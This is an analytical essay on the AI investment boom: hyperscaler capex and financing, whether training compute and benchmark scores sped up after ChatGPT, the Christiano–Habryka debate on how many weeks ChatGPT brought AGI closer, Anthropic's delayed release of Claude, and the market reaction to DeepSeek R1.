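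Wachter and Wachter put telecom investment at about 1.5% of US GDP at its peak. Capex at the five AI companies they examine was 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and is forecast to be 2.4% in 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI boom, because the companies' figures include spending abroad and on things other than AI. Fibre lasts for decades, whereas Wachter and Wachter assume AI servers have a useful life of four years, so if AI investment stopped, the computing left behind would lose its value much sooner.

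Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for their data centres out of current income, which made them safer than the telecom operators. That is changing. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta generated $498 billion in operating cash, only $1.3 billion more than they spent on capex. Operating cash had grown 24% in a year, while capex had nearly doubled. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in that period, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. The four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion in bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article reports a Bank of America estimate that hyperscaler capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and exceed available cash by about $163 billion.

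A reversal would therefore most likely begin with customers or financiers. If cloud revenue grew more slowly than the cost of replacing chips, new data centres would stop paying for themselves. If lenders asked for much higher interest, companies would have to cut back even if demand stayed healthy. Shareholders have already become less patient. After the results for the third quarter of 2026, the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value, and Alphabet fell by 13%. Slower growth in Google's search business contributed to Alphabet's fall, so it didn't only reflect concern about AI spending. Fitzgerald still expects capex of about $1 trillion in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down.

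Spending would probably fall as slowly as it rose. At the end of September 2026, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. A month later, Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers were $390 billion, up from $119 billion in April, with $203 billion due in its next financial year. Some buyers could renegotiate or pay to cancel, but many of the chips and buildings would arrive anyway. Share prices and new orders could therefore drop a year or more before total capex did, as they rose before it in 2023.

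## Whether training compute and capabilities grew faster after ChatGPT

Extra money for chips speeds up AI progress only if developers use the chips to build better models sooner. The training compute of leading models grew about four- to fivefold a year both before and after ChatGPT, so the investment boom did not noticeably change that pace. Test scores began to rise faster in 2024, but a new way of training models explains the timing at least as well as the extra money does.

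### The first models the boom could have paid for

The *GPT-4 System Card* says that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. OpenAI had therefore settled the model's size and done most of the computing before it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT affected only the finishing work, when OpenAI used feedback from the chatbot's users to improve GPT-4's behaviour. Because GPT-4 came out after ChatGPT, a chart that dates models by release can make progress seem to speed up in response to ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 was trained earlier.

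Developers could respond fastest with chips they already had. Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023, is the earliest very large model that Google's alarm over ChatGPT could have influenced. Newly bought chips took longer to have an effect, because Nvidia's sales did not jump until the quarter ending in July 2023, and buyers then needed months to install the chips and months more to train models on them. Few models released before 2024 could have been trained on those chips.

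New data centres took longer still. In September 2024 xAI's Colossus 1, in Memphis, set a record for computing power, with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs. Musk had registered xAI in March 2023, and it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Both the company and its main data centre came after ChatGPT, so Grok 4 is one of the clearest candidates for a model that the boom made possible. But Musk had co-founded OpenAI and might have started a rival without the boom.

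### Training compute before and after 2022

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, and 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 onward. The 90% confidence interval for the later estimate is 1.5 to 11.8, so growth could have slowed sharply or accelerated dramatically. Epoch AI also fitted curves with a sudden speed-up, a jump or ever-faster growth, but none was reliably better than a constant growth rate. For the ten largest models at any given time, it found that growth slowed around 2018, to about fourfold a year.

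Epoch AI found only weak evidence that the trend for language models jumped when ChatGPT was released. When Epoch AI allowed the trend to jump once, the best-fitting date was November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but the plausible dates ran from January 2018 to November 2023. The curve with a jump beat constant growth in only 35% of the trials in which Epoch AI resampled the data.

A more informative test is to extrapolate from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and came out in May 2020. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have reached 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4–8 × 10^25 by December 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 and Gemini Ultra about 5 × 10^25, so Google's first very large model after its alarm over ChatGPT used no more compute than the trend implied. However, Epoch AI derived the four- to fivefold rate partly from these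 same models. Data from before GPT-3 would have suggested anything from three- to sevenfold growth a year, a range wide enough to hide a moderate acceleration.

Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. It came out 2.3 years after GPT-4, so training compute grew about fourfold per year between the two models (the 2.3rd root of 25).

| Period | Training compute (FLOP) | Total growth | Growth per year |
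|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (May 2020 to March 2023) | 3 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25 | 67-fold | 4.5-fold |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 (March 2023 to July 2025) | 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | 25-fold | 4.0-fold |

The apparent slowdown is too small to mean much, because neither OpenAI nor xAI has published how much compute it used and both figures are estimates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At the low end, growth would have sped up from about 3-fold to 6-fold a year, and at the high end it would have slowed from about 6-fold to 3-fold. The Grok 4 figure also depends on a guess about how much compute xAI added after the model's initial training.

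Estimates based on many models are steadier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives an interval of four- to sixfold. Neither figure can be used to measure the effect of the huge spending of 2025 and 2026, because little is known about the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

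The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI, which links the surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100. The largest training runs did not grow unusually fast in 2023 or 2024, probably in part because leading developers were already expanding quickly and could not use many more chips in a single run at short notice. Many of the new chips also went to other companies, or to running models for customers.

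### Computing outside the final training run

The final training run has also become a poorer measure of the effort behind a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI very likely used more for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each previous whole-number version of GPT used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

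Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Pre-training is a model's initial training on text. Post-training covers the later stages, such as ChatGPT's training on human feedback. For reasoning models, it includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

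Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With new reasoning methods, tripling the small post-training budget improved performance at least as much as tripling the large pre-training budget. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Reasoning methods could match its performance with only $20 million of pre-training, although this tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies by test.

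OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have required more experiments, training problems and time, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI therefore thinks market pressure pushed OpenAI to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. If so, competition made the final training run smaller, at least for a while.

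Scaling up pre-training still worked for GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that relationship predicts. But developers had by then found ways to get similar gains with less compute.

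Meanwhile, OpenAI's total compute use kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and most of its 2024 compute went to experiments. Developers use experiments to choose a model's design, data and training methods, so a larger experimental budget can improve the next model even if the final training run shrinks.

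The computing used to serve customers matters too. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which would leave about $7 billion for purposes other than research, mainly serving customers. Reasoning models often do better when they use more computing to produce an answer, so additional chips can improve a model's results after training ends.

Counting all these uses, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is again about fourfold growth a year. These estimates start a year after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's total compute grew more slowly before it.

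### What 2022 budgets would have bought

The boom could have had a large effect even if training compute kept growing at the same rate, because that growth was expensive to sustain. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This growth began before ChatGPT, but continuing it required training budgets to keep multiplying.

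If developers had kept their budgets at the 2022 level, training compute could have grown only through better chips. Epoch AI calculates that computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI points to a similar figure. Each year since 2018, chips in frontier training runs have become 1.4 times as fast, while developers have used 1.7 times as many of them and run them 1.5 times as long. Using more chips for longer costs more money, so on a fixed budget only the gain in speed would have remained.

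The table applies the 49% figure to GPT-4's training compute to estimate the largest run that developers could have afforded in July 2025.

| Training budgets after March 2023 | Largest run in July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Frozen at GPT-4's level | 5 × 10^25 |
| Growing 2.4-fold a year | 4 × 10^26 |
| Actual largest known run (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 |

If training budgets had been frozen, training compute would have grown about 1.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the largest run would have used a tenth of Grok 4's compute. If budgets had grown at their long-run rate, the largest run would have been nearly as large as Grok 4's. Uncertainty in the cost trend alone gives that second estimate a range of 2.5–7 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes Grok 4's actual compute. Both estimates assume that chips would have improved as fast without the boom, but its effects on chip prices and designs are unclear.

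Training budgets would probably have grown even without ChatGPT. Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI by April 2022, and Google could easily have afforded a training run costing several hundred million dollars. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. Companies could therefore have financed larger final training runs until about 2025 without a boom, if their executives had remained willing.

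Experiments would have been harder to finance. OpenAI spent about $14 billion on research computing in 2024 and 2025 combined, by Epoch AI's estimates. That is more than Microsoft's entire investment, and OpenAI's revenue before ChatGPT was tiny. The surge therefore seems to have sustained an expensive trend rather than accelerated it, and it probably mattered more for experiments than for the final training runs shown in the charts. The frozen-budget estimate for 2025 is close to the size of GPT-5's final run, so a developer with GPT-4's budget might have been able to afford that run, but not the research that made it worthwhile.

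### When test scores sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best score at each date between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90% faster.

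Those lines are based on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% intervals run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the acceleration and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its start. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the bent line scored better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of trials, depending on the penalty for extra complexity. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, which would represent a gradual acceleration.

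Capabilities showed no sign of accelerating in the first year of the boom. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) was 126.2 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 126.5 when Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. Progress picked up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI's first reasoning models then raised the record to 136.6 in September and 142.7 in December.

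Those dates may explain why the bend falls in April, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. The steeper line therefore had to start earlier to reach the high scores of late 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. This approach predicted new results best across three measures of capability. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 6 for other models.

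METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put annual growth at about threefold before 2024 and about tenfold recently. The recent rate implies a doubling in less than four months.

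The acceleration itself is much better established than its size, which depends on the version of the test and the dates. Epoch AI, using METR's earlier results, found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024. Individual measurements are also rough. In those results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

### Competing explanations

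Each of the main explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Money arriving after a delay | Research computing grows first, then scores speed up on most kinds of test |
| Reasoning models | A jump in late 2024, with the largest gains in mathematics and programming |
| Other improvements in algorithms | Higher scores from the same training compute, even in models without reasoning |
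| Changes in measurement | A speed-up on tests that resemble developers' training tasks, and little elsewhere |

The delay between ordering chips and training on them is consistent with an acceleration in 2024. But the extra money doesn't seem to have worked mainly through larger training runs, since most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which set the ECI record in June 2024, used about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

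Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also evidence that algorithms were improving before reasoning models arrived. Its time horizon was about 19 minutes, compared with 5 for the original GPT-4, and an update in October 2024 raised it to 30. Some of this gain could have come from better training data, so "algorithms" here includes improvements in data.

The evidence for reasoning models is stronger, because their gains were large even when training compute was small. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI. GPT-4.5, not a reasoning model, scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 with roughly ten times the pre-training compute. Some of each gain came from other advances since 2023, but reasoning training must account for a good part of R1's, because R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 with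 far less training compute.

The acceleration may have been less general than the measurements suggest. Epoch AI found a speed-up on measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because computers can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for those conditions. But the measure includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change reliably.

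The ECI and METR's time horizon are also not independent measures. If developers train models heavily on the kinds of tasks that both include, both will rise whether or not other abilities improve. The ECI's units come from a statistical model, so a rise from 120 to 130 may not represent the same improvement as one from 140 to 150.

Money and reasoning models are the hardest explanations to separate, because money may have helped produce the models. Developers found the new methods through experiments, and experiments were OpenAI's largest use of computing in 2024. A rival built a reasoning model, R1, cheaply a few months after OpenAI did, but copying an idea is easier than discovering it. Settling the question would require OpenAI's internal records of when work on reasoning began, how much computing it used and whether a shortage of chips held it back.

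Developments after 2024 offer some indirect evidence. Compute for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it was such a small share of the total. Epoch AI warned in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and the LessWrong post predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. As post-training catches up with pre-training, further growth in both requires a larger total budget.

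By September 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the ECI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the trend line that started with the first reasoning models. Money may have become more important in sustaining the faster pace, but AI systems had also begun to do more of the research. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR cautioned that outsiders had to rely heavily on its judgment.

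The effect of the spending surge on the acceleration in capability cannot be separated from the effects of these other causes. Reasoning models best explain the timing of the acceleration, and the surge probably helped pay to develop and later improve them. How much later they would have arrived without the surge depends mainly on how much a shortage of compute would have slowed experiments.

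## How much sooner ChatGPT made advanced AI: estimates and objections

The comments under a blog post contain one of the few attempts to estimate how many weeks sooner advanced AI will arrive because of ChatGPT. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models until early 2021, published a defence of his research on RLHF. Critics had argued that such research sped up dangerous AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just proved the critics right.

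Christiano ended up estimating that ChatGPT's release had brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) 1–4 weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. AGI here means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Both were guessing without a model, but they explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to check it.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano argued in his post that RLHF did little for AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka found this baffling, since he saw RLHF as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

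Christiano disagreed about why ChatGPT succeeded and how much it sped up advanced AI. He attributed its success to its training for conversation, its ease of access and the public's ignorance of how far models had come since GPT-3. He wrote that this ignorance would have ended soon anyway, probably with GPT-4. He also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would count the same investment many times over, because Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the transformer and the income from other AI products had all influenced investment too.

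Habryka then explained his calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total varies by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion, and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of the product-driven half to have added $10 billion in investment. Habryka thought this reasonable for the biggest AI product in years, and said that even 40% would not seem crazy.

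Christiano then pointed out a statistical error that had made Habryka's claim look bolder than it was. Independent causes partly cancel each other out, so the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would together produce a typical swing of only $100 billion. Many things can therefore have a $10 billion effect without anyone counting the same money twice. This weakens Christiano's own complaint, but not his argument that GPT-4 would have attracted the money anyway.

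An extra $10 billion would raise Habryka's total by 2–5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. He guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI 1–2 weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. His estimate of 1–4 weeks covers everything that would have changed if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka had two reasons for a higher number. He thought more of the new money would go directly towards AGI, so he counted each dollar as 3–5 times as effective as an average dollar of AI investment. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. He worried more about new competitors than about lost time, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the specialist laboratories and expected them to make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation, since they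 can bear its costs more easily than smaller rivals.

### Checking the arithmetic

A simple formula gives a rough test of both estimates. Suppose that an input to AI research, such as training compute, grows by a factor of g every year, and that AGI arrives when the input reaches a certain level. If a release permanently raises the input by a fraction x, the input reaches that level sooner by

time gained = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

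where ln is the natural logarithm. This is simply the time that ordinary growth would have needed to multiply the input by 1 + x.

The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so 4.5 is a reasonable value for g. At that rate, a lasting rise of 2% gains 0.7 weeks and a rise of 5% gains 1.7 weeks, close to Christiano's 1–2 weeks. The same rise gains more time when growth is slower. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2023, and the table shows results for both rates. The rows from 25% upwards illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates of ChatGPT's effect.

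| Lasting rise in the input | Weeks gained if the input grows 4.5-fold a year | Weeks gained if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 8 | 13 |
| 50% | 14 | 23 |
| 100% | 24 | 39 |

Habryka gives extra weight to money for AGI, which turns his 2–5% into an effective rise of 6–25%. At the faster growth rate, this rise brings advanced AI 2–8 weeks sooner, so most of the 8–16 weeks he estimates would have to come from a more intense race. At the slower rate, it brings advanced AI 3–13 weeks sooner, and the money alone could account for much of his estimate. At the faster rate, Christiano's estimate of 1–4 weeks would require a lasting rise of 3–12%, and Habryka's would require 26–59%.

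Diminishing returns to research do not reduce these figures much. They reduce the progress that comes from both extra money and each month of ordinary growth, and the two effects almost cancel out. This holds as long as compute grows at a steady rate that doesn't depend on the models. If better models earn more revenue and companies spend it on chips, an early gain could grow.

Whether the rise lasts matters much more. If chip purchases grow 4.5-fold a year and ChatGPT adds 5% in the first year only, the extra chips make up about 0.9% of total purchases by the end of the second year. That puts the total about two days ahead of where it would otherwise be. A year later, the lead is half a day. This is why Christiano put the effect of a one-year rise at less than a week.

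### What later spending suggests

Habryka's total for 2023 was probably too high, as one commenter said at the time. The commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, with average salaries of $300,000 and two dollars spent on equipment for every dollar of pay, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. Each company had only about 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined.

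Later figures are closer to the commenter's guess. The five largest data-centre builders invested $150 billion in 2023, but probably spent only about $27 billion of it on Nvidia's products. If the total for AI was $50–100 billion, Habryka's $10 billion was a rise of 10–20%, which is larger than his overestimate of the total implied. A lasting rise of that size would bring advanced AI 3–6 weeks sooner at the faster growth rate.

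The $10 billion figure still looks fairly plausible for 2023. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by more than $30 billion that year, so ChatGPT would have to account for less than a third of the increase. But this comparison leaves out how much of the growth GPT-4 would have caused without ChatGPT, which was Christiano's main objection.

A fixed $10 billion a year would also matter less as the companies' spending grows. The same five companies expected to spend about $755 billion in 2026, so $10 billion would add only 1.3%, which is worth about three days. For the effect to stay at 5%, ChatGPT would still have to add about $38 billion a year to their spending. That is possible because the early boom helped create products that now bring in revenue, but no one can trace such a sum to one release.

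A much larger effect is harder to reconcile with the evidence on training compute. If ChatGPT were responsible for half of all AI computing today, it would have doubled the total and brought advanced AI about half a year sooner. But training compute grew no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it, so an increase that large is plausible only if growth would have slowed sharply without ChatGPT. In the extreme case, training budgets would have stayed at GPT-4's level without ChatGPT, and the largest training run of mid-2025 would have been a tenth of its actual size. The formula then gives a gain of about a year and a half. Neither Christiano nor Habryka suggested anything like this, and budgets would probably have grown anyway.

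### Would something else have started the boom?

The largest disagreement was about replaceability, meaning how soon something else would have had the same effect. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off an equally large boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate then implies that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by between 7% and 27% of that time, while Habryka's implies at least half of it and possibly all.

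Participants in another online debate, begun in 2023, argued about the same fraction. One guessed that competition from Anthropic had sped up the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and so brought advanced AI 3–5 months closer. This participant thought that releasing a product early brings AGI closer by at least as many months, because early money and talent attract more of both.

Another participant thought the effect was smaller. Research would have continued without ChatGPT, and the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and could have earned just as much. On this view, if investors and new staff simply need time to respond once the excitement begins, later developments would also come sooner because of ChatGPT, but if they respond to how good the models are, its release date hardly matters. The participant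 expected the truth to lie in between.

The evidence on spending also suggests that an earlier alarm gets some data centres running sooner, but that by 2025 spending depended more on revenue, and therefore on what the models could do. So a few weeks seems more likely than the full 15, and Christiano's upper figure seems easier to defend than his lower one.

It is less certain that GPT-4 would have had the same effect. OpenAI might have sold it mainly to developers, as it had sold GPT-3, leaving the public unaware for longer. Habryka generally saw technological history as more dependent on chance than Christiano did, and he thought few rivals could have made a comparable chatbot. Apart from Anthropic, which employed some former OpenAI staff, he knew of no other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training.

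Habryka later cited Bing's chatbot as evidence. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka considered the result too erratic to sell. Another commenter blamed poor training data instead, because earlier models without RLHF, including LaMDA, did not repeat themselves as Bing's chatbot did. The example is weak evidence because neither Habryka nor the commenter knew how Microsoft had trained the model.

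Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, preferred a press report of more than 30 million users after two months because its sources were two people with knowledge of the numbers. The lower figure is weaker support for such a large revision.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

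According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began offering it to the public once the model was no longer so far ahead of what others had released. Anthropic explained that it generally did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them.

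Dario Amodei later said in a podcast interview, covered in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), that the company had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, he considered the race under way and saw no further reason to wait. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. According to NDTV, Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months", and that the delay had cost Anthropic a great deal of money and probably kept it from leading in consumer AI.

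Both explanations came after ChatGPT's success, when restraint had become something to be proud of, and the arms-race one came more than three years later. A company with few staff and little computing power may also have had practical reasons not to serve millions of people. Still, the decision turned out to be expensive, and the 2023 post shows that Anthropic was already worried about competitive races.

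The episode supports Christiano's view that ChatGPT was replaceable. By the middle of 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a capable chatbot, and Microsoft was soon working on Bing chat. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, one of the others would probably have reached the public in the first half of 2023.

But the same facts partly support Habryka. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all held back their chatbots, so a few executives could delay the boom. They could not do so for long, because a single release was enough to lead the others to release theirs, and the company that released first won the customers.

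A company can also put pressure on its rivals without releasing anything. Willison notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. One forum commenter suspected that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but was only about 30% confident. If so, Anthropic's unreleased model helped cause the race the company was trying to avoid.

The months Amodei mentioned are also months until the start of the boom, not until AGI. If Anthropic delayed the boom by three months, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT implies that this will delay AGI by about one to three and a half weeks. Even the three months are uncertain, since a chatbot from a little-known company might not have attracted the same attention.

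### Christiano's later views

Christiano stood by his position in a footnote he added to his post long afterwards. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He wrote that this probably put him among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He did not think that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm.

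Christiano was less relaxed about ChatGPT itself in an interview with Patel published in October 2023, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done more harm than good, but he was unsure because it had also made governments and the public prepare for AI much faster. He still expected that without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would have had a similar impact, or GPT-4.5 if GPT-4 had not.

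In the same interview, Christiano estimated that if AI development slowed by a year, developers would later make up half to two thirds of the lost time by catching up on easy improvements. At that rate, a 15-week delay would shrink to 5–7 weeks, more than the 1–4 weeks he had given in January. The two estimates are compatible because he was now talking about slowing AI development as a whole, whereas holding back ChatGPT would have kept a product from the public while OpenAI and its rivals went on training new models.

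## DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5: two shocks to expectations in 2025

In January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 led investors to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had expected. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5 led many commentators to conclude that progress was slowing. Both reactions went further than the test results justified. Either might have discouraged spending on AI, but the largest companies committed more money in the months after each.

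### A month between the cost figure and the sell-off

DeepSeek is an AI company that grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. In late December 2024 it released a language model, V3, and a paper, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. Willison wrote about the figure the same day, noting that Meta had used 11 times as much chip time to train a model that looked weaker. Nvidia's shares still reached a record high less than two weeks later, and the sell-off came only at the end of January.

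| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a free web preview of its reasoning model, R1 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes the cost figure |
| 15 January 2025 | DeepSeek announces a free phone app, which runs on V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, which users can try on its website and in the app |
| 27 January 2025 | The app is ahead of ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart; Nvidia loses $589 billion in market value |

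Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors worried that if developers could train a leading model for a few million dollars, they might not need the data centres that Nvidia's customers were planning.

R1 showed that DeepSeek could roughly match o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on general sale, only four months after OpenAI had shown the first version of o1. But R1 hardly changed the cost figure. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, which Epoch AI estimated cost about $1 million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that DeepSeek later put the main part of that training at $294,000.

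The holidays may explain part of the delay. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that V3 came out while most Western AI researchers were on their Christmas break. But both the researchers and the traders were back at work by early January.

The free app probably mattered more. Taboga finds that share prices moved after outside analyses and figures on the app's popularity had begun to circulate. Most investors can't judge a technical paper, but they can read a download chart. Even a trader who had understood the paper in December had little reason to sell until others were likely to sell too.

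R1 also showed its reasoning before its answer, whereas o1 showed only the answer. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reports that users found this fascinating and sometimes valued the reasoning more than the result. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei suspected that showing the reasoning was one of the main reasons for the attention R1 received, and noted that it was an interface choice unrelated to the model itself.

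Visible reasoning alone was not enough to cause this reaction, since the November preview already had it. *Reasoning Revealed* describes that preview as free for up to 50 messages a day and comparable to an early version of o1. Google had also released a reasoning model a month before R1. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, considered it as good as R1 and cheaper, yet it attracted almost no attention. They attribute the difference to Google's poor marketing and to surprise that a Chinese company had done so well. As with ChatGPT, the reaction to R1 seems to have needed a combination of a capable model, free access and something striking for users to share.

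It is hard to say whether public excitement moved the market or the other way round. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, but that date was chosen partly because of the market fall.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with US export controls.

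The number of hours is credible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training run needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

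Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done this in the reported time of about 55 days at only 23% of their theoretical speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training compute to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number.

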